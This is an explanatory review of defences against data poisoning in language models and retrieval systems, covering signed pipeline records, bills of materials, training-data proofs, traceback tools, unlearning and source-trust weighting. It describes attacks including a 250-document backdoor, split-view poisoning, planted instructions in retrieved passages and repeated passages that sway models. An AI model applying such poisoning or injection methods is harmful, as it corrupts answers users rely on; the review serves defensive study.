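One option is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect roughly 90% of articles from a badly timed edit. Another is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day. By the researchers' figures, editors undo half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting would cut surviving vandalism by a factor of five. Neither option works against an edit too subtle for editors to notice. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

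### Signing each step of a pipeline

A hash of a downloaded file protects only that file, but training data passes through many programs before it reaches a model. Pipeline attestation extends the protection to the whole pipeline by having software sign a statement at each step containing hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. If the output hash from text extraction matches the input hash for filtering, nobody altered the text between the two steps.

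*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel. It is intended for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and download datasets and models from public repositories, but don't fully trust either.

Suppose the company uses the provider's machines to clean a batch of fine-tuning examples and train a model on them. A monitoring program first hashes every input file. The cleaning program then runs inside a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program's memory from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of which software is running. The monitoring program then hashes the output and uses a key generated in the protected environment to sign a record of the inputs, the software and the output. Training produces a similar record, which includes the hash of the cleaning record. An auditor can follow these hashes from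 the finished model back to the original files.

Atlas writes the records in C2PA's format and stores them in a log. Operators can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed, because a single hash at the top of the log depends on every entry below it. The log also holds the expected hashes of approved files and programs. Before a step accepts a file, a verification service checks who signed the file's record and whether the file's hash matches the expected one. It then checks that the earlier step ran as expected and traces the file's history as far back as the company's policy requires.

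This would expose a provider who added poisoned examples after cleaning but before training, because the training input would no longer match the cleaning output. If the provider instead rewrote the cleaning program to add them, the processor's statement would show unapproved software. But if the contractor who wrote the original training examples had poisoned them from the start, all the records would still be correct.

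The researchers tested Atlas while fine-tuning BERT (an early language model) and a model that ranks search results. In these preliminary tests, it added less than 8% overhead to training. They ran no attacks, so they support their security claims only by argument, assuming that the log, the verifiers and the processor's protections are all sound. They also report that the hardware support was weaker for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training large models. The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of attesting a pretraining run like Olmo 3's.

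Atlas builds its log on Rekor, part of Sigstore, which software developers use to obtain signing credentials and check signatures. Developers can also adopt only part of the design. The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation covers the finished files, so a user can tell that a model is the one its publisher released, but not how the publisher made it. Another tool, in-toto, checks that the expected people carried out each step in the expected order.

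A shared log also helps against an attack that signatures alone don't prevent, in which a dishonest or hacked maintainer signs two versions of a dataset and sends the poisoned one to a single victim. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of addresses, captions and hashes, so that users can confirm they all have the same list.

### Bills of materials

Manufacturers have long kept bills of materials, which list the parts in a product, and software companies now keep them for the code they reuse. An AI bill of materials can list the datasets and models that went into a system. RAND includes one format, the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials, among the ready-made tools for tracking provenance. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company that keeps these lists can look up which of its models used it.

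On its own, though, a bill of materials only records what the supplier claims. A supplier can omit a dataset by mistake or on purpose, and Spoczynski and colleagues list false declarations among the threats Atlas must address. An entry that names a dataset without a hash also leaves the buyer unsure which version the supplier used. Attestations from the pipeline can supply the missing evidence.

### Proving which data a model learned from

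Someone who receives only a finished model may want proof that it was trained on the dataset its developer names. The direct way to check is to repeat the training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to commit the developer to a particular set of training data, so that a checker can later verify all or part of the training. This guarantees only that the developer used the data provided, as the paper acknowledges, so the check would still succeed if that data were poisoned.

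*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a related method called proof of learning. The developer hands over checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and lists the data used between them. The verifier retrains from one checkpoint on the listed data and rejects the proof if the result is too far from the next checkpoint. Doing this for every interval amounts to training the model again. The verifier also has to know that the first checkpoint was not already trained on a private dataset. Developers may not want to reveal their weights.

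*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Models temporarily overfit to their training data, and one of the paper's methods uses this to test whether training included a particular example. In another, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The paper's procedures caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning.

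*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says the protocol doesn't apply when the developer can't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning. It also leaves to future research how to prove that a model did not use certain data. For defending against poisoning, this may be more useful than proving what data the model did use. Anthropic's backdoor needed only 250 documents, so evidence that a model learned from a clean dataset gives little assurance if the developer could have added 250 other documents unnoticed.

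*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) is designed to let the developer keep both the data and the weights private. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The paper's running example is a hospital that lets a company fine-tune a model on its records.

The hospital hashes the dataset and signs the hash together with a description. The company fine-tunes a base model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get a difference, ΔW, for each layer. Software then derives a list of unpredictable numbers, v, from secret values tied to the signed description. It multiplies ΔW and v entry by entry and adds up the results to get a single number, B = ΔW · v, which acts as a fingerprint of the change in that layer.

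With each answer from the model, the user receives a proof of five statements:

- The hospital's signature on the description is valid.
- The company derived v correctly.
- The company calculated B correctly.
- ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights.
- The proof belongs to this question and this answer.

None of these statements concerns the training itself. The company could obtain the signed dataset, fine-tune on something else, and calculate ΔW and B from the result, and all five would still be true. The paper's formal test of soundness counts a proof as forged only if the proof relies on a description that the hospital never signed. Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof also shows that the dataset influenced the model. But they deliberately avoid proving each training step, and they suggest combining ZKPROV with a separate system that does. They also assume that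 the hospital is honest, and the proof doesn't cover the base model's training, so poison in the hospital's data or the base model would go undetected.

The experiment ran on a laptop, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 800 training examples. The paper reports that producing a proof takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another, so the practical overhead is unclear.

### What security agencies advise

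*AI Data Security*, joint guidance issued in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other security agencies, endorses much of this approach. The agencies recommend that organisations sign a dataset when they take it in and, where feasible, store it in a signed, append-only database that records each lasting modification as a new entry. They also advise developers to verify the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, to stop and audit the whole database. For split-view poisoning and frontrunning, the agencies largely repeat the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

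They are more pessimistic about data crawled from the open web, which has no trusted curator and no original version to check a hash against. They suggest trusting information only when it appears on many different sites. They add that an organisation that lacks the resources to vet such data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Developers of large language models would find this advice hard to follow, because so much of a pretraining mixture like Olmo 3's comes from Common Crawl.

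The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This could discourage carelessness, but a supplier can honestly certify a dataset that contains undetected poison.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published separate guidance on AI supply chains that October, and agencies from seven other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, joined a revised version in March 2026. The Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on quarantining and testing data before using it internally. The full text, which New Zealand's agency also publishes (NCSC-NZ, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*), says organisations should keep outside data on isolated machines while they run automated tests for poison and other malicious content, and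 should require an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation.

### Poison that arrives before the signature

The revised guidance recommends hashes and signatures too, but warns that they only verify that data matches its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If an intruder altered the allowance on the tax authority's page before the crawler arrived, the developer would sign the false page, and extraction, filtering and deduplication would each add a correct attestation. Two years later, an auditor could trace the records back from the model and confirm that nobody had made an unauthorised change between the crawl and the training data, although the allowance was wrong throughout.

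## The view that records are mainly for tracing and removing poison

Checks at entry will sometimes miss poison, so some researchers think provenance is most useful afterwards, when an operator needs to trace the poison to its source and remove the rest.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, made this case for training data. They pointed out that attackers routinely break new defences soon after publication, and that some attacks avoid the defence altogether, such as when an intruder breaks into a server after the developer has scanned the training data for poison but before training begins. They also expected tracing to deter attackers. An attacker whose poison is caught by a filter can revise it and try again, but a single successful trace could identify the attacker. Deterrence seems plausible for a contractor who supplies fine-tuning examples under a signed contract,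 but less so for a stranger who buys an expired domain under a false name.

Tracing also can't start until somebody notices a problem, and the poison keeps working until then. A person who gets the wrong tax allowance from a chatbot may believe it, and the people who see a backdoor in action may have no reason to report it.

### Lineage graphs

To trace an error, an investigator needs to know which earlier data each piece of data came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, has published PROV, a general vocabulary for recording this. The *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains its three main concepts. An entity is a thing, such as a page, a chunk or a dataset. An activity uses entities or produces new ones, as text extraction does. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, and one agent can act on behalf of another, as an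 employee does for a company.

The links between them form a graph. Here is a small one for the tax page, with activities in parentheses. The arrows point back in time, as is the convention in PROV, and "page text" is the same entity in both lines.

```
chunk 3 → (splitting) → page text → (extraction) → tax page → tax authority

model → (fine-tuning) → training example → (question writing) → page text
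```

A backward query starts from something suspicious and follows the arrows. In the primer's example, a blogger spots a likely error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance record shows that Derek, who works for a chart company, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart. The mistake could be in the dataset, in the list, or in how Derek combined them or drew the chart. The blogger still has to find out which, but has only these four places to check and knows whom to ask.

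A forward query goes against the arrows, from the tax page to everything that came from it. An operator who learns that the page is false needs this query, because deleting only the page would leave the chunk in the index and the training example in the fine-tuning set. The query misses anything the records leave out. For example, if a deduplication program merged two copies of the page and recorded the address of only one, a forward query from the other copy would find nothing.

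### RAGtrap

Kapelinski and Kreutz designed RAGtrap to make both kinds of query fast in a retrieval index. It records a single step, from source to chunk. When a chunk enters the retrieval index, the system signs a provenance record for it and updates two lookup tables. The content-hash index lists the chunks with a given hash, and the source index lists the chunks from a given source.

If a user reports a wrong tax allowance and the operator suspects a particular chunk, the traceback procedure works as follows:

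1. The software computes the hash of the suspect text.
2. It looks up that hash in the content-hash index.
3. It checks that all the matching records name the same source.
4. It verifies the signature and returns the source.

If no record matches, or if the records name different sources, the software returns no source at all.

An operator who concludes that the source is compromised can then revoke it. The software deletes every chunk listed for that source in the source index and marks the source so that the system refuses its later content. RAGShield also records sources, but for whole documents, and its paper describes no way to remove everything a compromised source supplied.

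Kapelinski and Kreutz tested traceback on 1,000 suspect passages, the ten top-ranked for each of 100 questions. Half were poison from the PoisonedRAG attack, and the rest were clean. The software traced 99% of the poisoned passages to a source. Each lookup took 78.7 microseconds and needed no request to a language model.

The software missed five poisoned passages because an honest source had supplied identical text. An attacker with two websites could exploit this by posting the same passage on both, and the lookup would then identify neither site. An operator who had logged the chunk's identifier could probably avoid this problem by opening that chunk's record directly.

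The researchers also simulated an investigator who has only an inexact copy of the passage, perhaps from an answer log or a fresh crawl of the page, by rewriting some of the poisoned passages at random before looking them up. Recall fell to 0.69 when each passage had a 30% chance of being rewritten, and to 0.50 when the chance was 50%. The drop occurs because the lookup uses exact hashes. An operator can avoid it by logging which chunks the model received for each answer and reading those chunks back from the index.

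### What revocation saved, and why

To test revocation, Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents, each mixing clean Wikipedia chunks with three planted passages. Deleting every document that contained poison removed 1,290 chunks, of which 672 (52%) were clean. Revoking the attacker's source removed the 618 planted chunks and no clean ones. Deleting whole documents is more wasteful when each contains less poison. With one planted passage per document, 77% of the deleted chunks were clean.

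This result depends heavily on how Kapelinski and Kreutz labelled the data. The datasets didn't record who supplied each passage, so the researchers assigned the source identities themselves, giving all the poisoned passages to one attacker and everything else to honest sources. Revoking the attacker's identity was therefore bound to remove all the poison and nothing else. A real attacker could spread the poison over many domains, and the operator would have to discover each one.

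Clean and planted passages may also share an identity. In the paper's sample record, the source identity is just the website's domain name. If an intruder added one false paragraph to the tax authority's site, it would have the same identity as every other chunk from the site, and revoking that identity would delete all the authority's guidance. The saving of 672 clean chunks is therefore realistic only if the operator knows who wrote each part of a page, as a wiki's edit history might show.

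In the paper's speed test on a collection of 4.4 million chunks, finding and deleting 100 of them took 42.8 microseconds with the source index and 208 milliseconds without it. Even the slower method takes only a fifth of a second, so the main benefit of the index is knowing which chunks to delete. Neither time includes updating a real database or clearing its caches. Each record takes up 575 bytes, or about 400 megabytes in total for an index the size of GOV.UK Chat's.

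RAGtrap relies on the operator to keep the signing key safe, and on an analyst or a separate detector to identify the suspect chunk or source.

### Finding the poison without records

Many operators have never kept such records, and several methods try to identify the responsible passages from the text alone. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It fetches the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer. The model is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true. The system removes every passage that gets a yes and repeats the process until the top five all get a no.

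Across three attacks and three sets of questions, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly. It did almost as well when the attacker added a sentence to each poisoned passage claiming that the passage supported the correct answer.

Since the model disregards whether a passage is true and has no information about intent, it would presumably also flag an official page that gave last year's allowance by mistake. The flag would help the operator correct the answer but would not be evidence of an attack. Zhang and colleagues also propose deleting the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, they conclude that the model that answered is at fault. This check would not distinguish an honest mistake in the index from a planted one, because deleting either could correct the answer.

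A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. For one of these attacks, Phantom, RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned passages on one set of questions and 87% on another. The paper attributes these misses to instructions inside the poisoned passages, which misled the model judging them. After the researchers deleted everything RAGForensics had flagged, the four attacks still succeeded between 55% and 97% of the time, depending on the attack and the questions.

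Their own system, RAGOrigin, replaces the model's verdict with a score. It ranks passages by their similarity to the question, takes them five at a time, and has a model answer from each group. It stops when half the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen passages to examine. It then measures three things about each passage *u*:

- ES(*u*) is the similarity between the passage's embedding and the question's.
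- SC(*u*) is how probable a small language model finds the question, given the passage.
- GC(*u*) is how probable the same model finds the wrong answer, given the passage and the question.

The system puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them to get a responsibility score:

RS(*u*) = [ES(*u*) + SC(*u*) + GC(*u*)] / 3

A clustering program then divides the passages into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and labels the high-scoring group as poisoned. In the main tests, which covered nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged no more than 3% of clean passages and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. But the clustering always produces two groups, so it would label some passages as poisoned even if nobody had planted any, and the operator therefore needs some other reason to suspect an attack.

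Kapelinski and Kreutz ran both systems on the same 1,000 passages they had used to test RAGtrap:

| | RAGtrap | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Recorded source of the passage | Poisoned or clean | Poisoned or clean |
| Time per passage | 78.7 microseconds | 1.7 seconds | 64.5 milliseconds |
| Model requests per passage | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of poisoned passages found | Not applicable | 96% | 100% |
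| Share of clean passages wrongly flagged | Not applicable | 13% | 1% |

RAGForensics flagged more clean passages in Kapelinski and Kreutz's test than in its own paper, possibly because they used a smaller model as the judge. The large differences in speed matter little to an operator investigating one complaint, since even RAGForensics would get through five passages in under ten seconds.

More importantly, records can lead to poison nobody has complained about. Someone who plants a false tax allowance may also have planted a false pension age. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin examine only passages close to the reported question, so they would probably miss the pension passage. Revoking the source would remove that passage before anyone asked about pensions. An operator could use RAGOrigin to find the passage behind the complaint, then use the provenance record to find everything else from the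 same source.

Testing passages one at a time becomes slow when a model's input contains tens of thousands of tokens. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each token affects the processing of another. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, since most tokens carry little information about the passage's influence. It repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, because several poisoned passages with the same message can otherwise divide the attention between them. On one set of questions, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted instructions, and 95% of what it flagged was planted. An earlier method, TracLLM, scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM.

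*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system designed to detect poisoning without waiting for a user to complain. TRACE examines the retrieved passages before the model answers and raises an alert if the same influential words recur in several of them. Planted passages often repeat the attacker's answer, but clean passages that agree with one another can also trigger an alert. In tests on 17 sets of clean passages that strongly supported a correct answer, TRACE raised false alerts 39% of the time. An official index in which many pages state the same tax allowance might therefore produce many false alerts.

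### Tracing a trained model's behaviour

When the poison is in the training data, the model's input may contain no suspicious passage to examine. The investigator has to search the training set, where every example may have affected the weights.

Shan and colleagues built an early tool for this search. It needs the model, the full training set and one example of the misbehaviour, meaning an input *x* and the wrong output *y*. The tool estimates how each training example affects the weights and sorts the examples into two clusters with different effects. It then adjusts the model to forget one of the clusters, and compares the original model *F* with the adjusted model *F*⁻:

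ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*)

Here ℓ is the loss, which is lower when a model is more confident in the output *y*. If the inequality holds, the model is at least as confident in the wrong output without the cluster, so the cluster was probably not responsible. The tool sets that cluster aside and divides the remaining examples again, until it can no longer find a cluster that satisfies the inequality.

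The researchers tested the tool on image classifiers and a malware detector. In every test, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poison, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. Each trace took between 2 and 209 minutes. But the largest training set had only 2.6 million images, and in the tests of backdoors in image classifiers, the attacker poisoned 10% of the data by default. Finding Anthropic's 250 documents among the billions in a pretraining corpus would be much harder. The tool identifies training examples, so an investigator still needs provenance records to find out who supplied them.

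Influence functions, an older method, estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. When Shan and colleagues tried the method on a small image dataset, less than 69% of the examples it flagged were poison, and it found less than 69% of the poison. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Poisoned examples are hard to identify partly because they work as a group, and each may have only a slight effect on its own. A later paper, *Delta-Influence* (2024), uses influence functions to find the poison that an unlearning method should remove.

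A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's Olmo models by finding stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. If a model gave a false tax allowance in a distinctive sentence, the search might find the page the sentence came from. But a match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same claim from other pages that worded it differently. The search would also help little against a backdoor like Anthropic's, because the random gibberish that the backdoor produces need not match any training document.

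### Removing poison from a trained model

Once the developer has found the poison, the most reliable remedy is to delete it and train again from a checkpoint saved before training reached the first poisoned example. If the poison was in a fine-tuning set, the pretrained model can serve as that checkpoint. If it was in the pretraining corpus, a record of the order in which training used the data would show which checkpoint to choose.

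For pretraining, a clean checkpoint may save very little retraining. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random points in the training order, the first one comes on average 1/251 (0.4%) of the way through the run, so the developer would have to repeat almost everything. The saving is much larger if all the poison came from a dataset that the developer added near the end.

Retraining works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that any poison left in the training data can restore the backdoor in the new model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data. Even when the researchers identified 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them, the harm was not removed. The same could easily happen with a language model. If an attacker had planted 1,250 documents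 like Anthropic's and the developer found 80% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough to create the backdoor in Anthropic's experiment.

Machine unlearning aims to avoid retraining by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method all the poisoned examples, so incomplete tracing could not explain a failure. None of the eight undid every attack. The researchers concluded that unlearning was not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

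One of their tests shows why it is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. The researchers added random noise to some training examples and kept a copy of the noise. It had little effect on the model's accuracy, but training left a statistical correlation between the noise and the model's gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. If unlearning had completely removed the influence of these examples, the stored noise would be no more correlated with the gradients than fresh random noise. A developer who checked only that the model still answered well, or that a known trigger no longer worked, could miss this kind of correlation.

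Other results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has identified the poison, and finds that success varies with the type of attack and its settings. In one test on an image classifier, a method that had coped with 2,500 poisoned images failed to preserve the model's accuracy when there were 5,000. But *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed one kind of backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster improved on SSD, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. So unlearning can sometimes succeed where retraining on incompletely cleaned data would fail, but a developer facing an unfamiliar attack can't reliably predict whether it will.

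Provenance records can make retraining safer by helping the developer remove poison that tracing has missed. If several bad examples come from one contractor, the developer can remove everything that contractor supplied, including examples that look harmless, and then retrain. Losing a few thousand fine-tuning examples may matter little. Removing all of Wikipedia from a pretraining corpus because of a few malicious edits would be a much greater loss, so the developer might prefer to keep the source but rely on it less.

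## The view that origin is evidence to be weighed

Some researchers would admit data from both good and doubtful sources and use the record of origin afterwards. A personal website that states a tax allowance is probably right, but if the tax authority's page gives a different figure, the authority's is more likely to be correct. A system that records each page's source can give the authority more weight without excluding the website. A developer can also use the record to sort training data by supplier and test whether each supplier's data does harm.

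This approach can use weak evidence of origin, such as a web address, that would not satisfy a rule requiring signatures. But it lets in some poisoned data, and it works only if the weights or the tests are good.

### Testing each supplier's data

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, describe what they believe was the first defence to filter training data by provenance. They write that people had previously used provenance records mainly to investigate attacks after the damage was done. Their method assumes that an attacker controls only some of the sources, such as a few sensors in a network or a few Twitter accounts. If the developer groups the data by source, most of the poison should then be in a few groups.

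For each group of examples that share an origin, the developer trains one model with the group and another without it, then compares their accuracy on examples known to be clean. If the model does better without the group, the developer drops it. An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests every example separately. Testing whole groups takes far fewer training runs, and the effect of poisoning is easier to see because a group of poisoned examples changes accuracy more than a single one does.

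A developer with no clean examples can split all the data at random into one half for training and one for evaluation. The attacker's data then ends up in both halves, and Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small simulation. The model has to predict a label, 0 or 1, from a number *x*. For the 200 legitimate points, the probability that the label is 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so a good model should switch from predicting 0 to predicting 1 at about *x* = 0. The attacker adds 10 points at *x* = 10 and 20 points at *x* = 1, all labelled 0.

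| Suspect source in training data? | Suspect source in evaluation data? | Model switches to 1 at | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2.84 | 82% |
| No | Yes | −0.20 | 78% |
| No | No | −0.20 | 93% |

Removing the poison from the training data almost corrects the model, yet its accuracy seems to fall from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data also contains the attacker's points. Those points have the label 0 at *x* = 1, so the model's correct prediction of 1 counts as an error. A developer who relied on this result would keep the poison in the training data. When the developer also removes the suspect source from the evaluation data, accuracy rises to 93%. The developer needs the provenance record to identify which evaluation points to remove.

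The paper's main experiments cover only the version with clean examples. They use support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, and simulated devices that each send only poisoned data or only legitimate data. In one test, 2 of 12 devices were hostile and the attack reduced accuracy by about 20%. The defence needed at least 120 clean examples to help, and with 280 it brought accuracy close to that of a model trained without poison. It also beat an improved version of RONI.

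The defence worked less well in other tests. When 30% of devices were hostile and each device supplied 50 examples, accuracy was 50% without a defence, 73% with the provenance defence and 93% with all the poison removed. When only 10% were hostile, accuracy was slightly lower with the defence (83%) than without it (86%), probably because the defence discarded honest devices by mistake. With 100 examples per device, the defence stopped helping once half the devices were hostile.

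### Why this doesn't carry over to large models

The method needs a training run for every source. That is easy with 12 devices and a small classifier, and perhaps feasible for a fine-tuning set from ten contractors. Nobody could repeat the pretraining of a model like Olmo 3 once for every website in its corpus. Combining websites into larger groups would reduce the number of runs, but discarding a group that failed the test would remove more unpoisoned text.

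A backdoor would probably also pass. Baracaldo and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy, whereas backdoor attacks cause targeted misbehaviour "while preserving clean accuracy" (*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026). If the model does equally well with and without the attacker's group, the developer has no reason to drop that group. The developer could measure something other than accuracy, but would need to know what to look for. A page with a false tax allowance could also be missed, since it might change the answer to only one question in a test of thousands.

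Testing sources one at a time also works poorly against an attacker who controls several. If two contractors each supplied 250 poisoned documents like those in Anthropic's backdoor experiment, removing either contractor's data would still leave enough poison for the backdoor to work. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

### Weighting search results by trust

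In a retrieval index, an operator can use origin without retraining anything. RAGShield ranks each passage by combining its similarity to the question with the trust level of its source:

score = similarity × trust^α

Patil sets trust at 1.0 for legal texts such as the Federal Register, 0.8 for an agency's own publications, 0.6 for reports by oversight bodies, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or older material of unknown origin. The exponent α controls how much weight trust receives.

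Suppose a user asks about the tax allowance. An unsigned page written to match the question has a similarity score of 0.90 and a trust score of 0.1. The tax authority's page has a similarity score of 0.70 and a trust score of 0.8.

| α | Score of unsigned page | Score of official page | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Unsigned |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | Unsigned |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.56 | Official |

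The two pages tie at an α of about 0.12. But a very high α can favour a page that hardly addresses the question. At α = 3, a Federal Register page with a similarity of only 0.40 would outrank the tax authority's page, by 0.40 to 0.36.

The model can also read passages ranked below the first. If the system retrieves five passages and the index holds only three good ones, the unsigned page may still be included. Patil therefore adds minimum trust levels for sensitive subjects, such as 0.6 for financial questions and 0.8 for legal and medical ones. For those subjects, the system again refuses passages below the minimum instead of only ranking them lower.

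Patil's experiments don't show whether weighting by trust helps. RAGShield's other layers had already stopped the attacks, so the attack success rate was 0% at every α tested from 0 to 3, including α = 0, where the formula ignores trust.

### Estimating which sources are reliable

Patil's trust levels come from the operator's judgement, which is a reasonable basis for ranking government documents but harder to apply to thousands of websites. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose estimating reliability by checking sources against one another. Their system, RA-RAG, works as follows:

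1. It prepares a set of factual questions and has a language model answer each one separately from each source's documents.
2. It gives every source the same weight and takes a vote on each question.
3. It scores each source by how often its answers match the winning answers, leaving out questions on which the source has nothing relevant.
4. It converts the scores into new weights and votes again, repeating until the weights settle.

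If there are *N* sources, a source with estimated reliability *w* gets a weight of *Nw* − 1. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its vote counts slightly against its own answer.

For each question, RA-RAG consults the most reliable sources with relevant information, usually four, and takes a vote weighted by their estimated reliability. In one of the paper's examples, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and a third gave November 2017. An unweighted vote picked 2018, which was wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the third at 0.89, and it correctly picked 2017.

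Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, each either honest, with true information 90% of the time, or hostile, with true information 10% of the time. With seven hostile sources, RA-RAG answered 56% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for a plain vote and 29% for ordinary retrieval. RA-RAG did as well as a system that was given every source's true reliability.

Cross-checking works even when most of the sources are hostile, probably because of how the researchers built the hostile sources. They picked each false entry at random from nine wrong answers, so hostile sources often contradicted one another while honest ones agreed. A real attacker with seven websites would put the same false tax allowance on all of them. The seven would win the first vote, RA-RAG would rate them as reliable, and the tax authority's weight would fall.

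The method did fairly well on real sources whose claims had already been fact-checked. It compared claims from two politicians and a news account on X with Google News results, and estimated reliabilities of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66. Fact-checks gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The researchers expect more difficulty with specialised topics, where there is less to compare. They also note that the estimates need regular updates, since a reliable account that someone hacks would keep its high weight for a while.

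### Using search rank as a sign of reliability

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats a document's search ranking as evidence of its reliability. It assumes that an attacker can more easily plant a document in a low position than in a high one, because companies such as Google have spent decades making it hard for spammers to reach the top of the results.

One model answers the question from each document separately, and another checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another, and so do 1, 2 and 5. The system gives only 1, 2 and 3 to the model that writes the final answer.

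Shen and colleagues prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that any malicious document survives this procedure shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The guarantee comes from the size of the honest majority and doesn't depend on rank. Its conditions are demanding. With ten documents, two of them malicious, it requires that the checker wrongly report a contradiction between honest answers in at most about 6% of cases. Their checker scored about 91% on a standard test, though that test measures something slightly different.

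Rank matters more in a second version, designed for more documents. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, has the model answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be picked than the one ranked just above it. Across the 40 picks, the top document should appear about four times, while the bottom one has about a 2% chance of appearing at all.

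The researchers attacked one document at a time with prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model in the text. The table shows what share of one set of questions GPT-4o-mini answered correctly. RobustRAG, the defence that combines answers from separate passages, does not use rank.

| Position of the malicious document | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
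| No attack | 65% | 63% | 69% |
| 1st | 30% | 61% | 61% |
| 25th | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| 50th | 49% | 63% | 69% |

Both defences help greatly, but ReliabilityRAG has no real advantage when the attacker holds the top position. The paper reports a similar pattern in tests that planted falsehoods instead of instructions.

These directly test reliability weighting against deliberate attacks, but search rank is not a record of origin. If an index ranks passages only by similarity to the question, an attacker can often reach the top by copying the wording of likely questions, and the assumption that high positions are hard to reach would fail. The second version accepts any numerical weights, so an operator could use trust scores based on provenance instead.

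### Telling the model where a passage came from

A simpler option is to put the source's name beside each passage and let the model decide how much to trust it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models respond to such labels. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and varied the invented source attached to each table. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured a table with any source over one without.

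All 13 models switched to favouring the social media user when that same user's table appeared twice and the government's once. When the researchers listed two social media users above a single table, the models stayed with the government, so the repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of supporters. Attackers can easily exploit this, since they often plant several passages per question when targeting retrieval systems.

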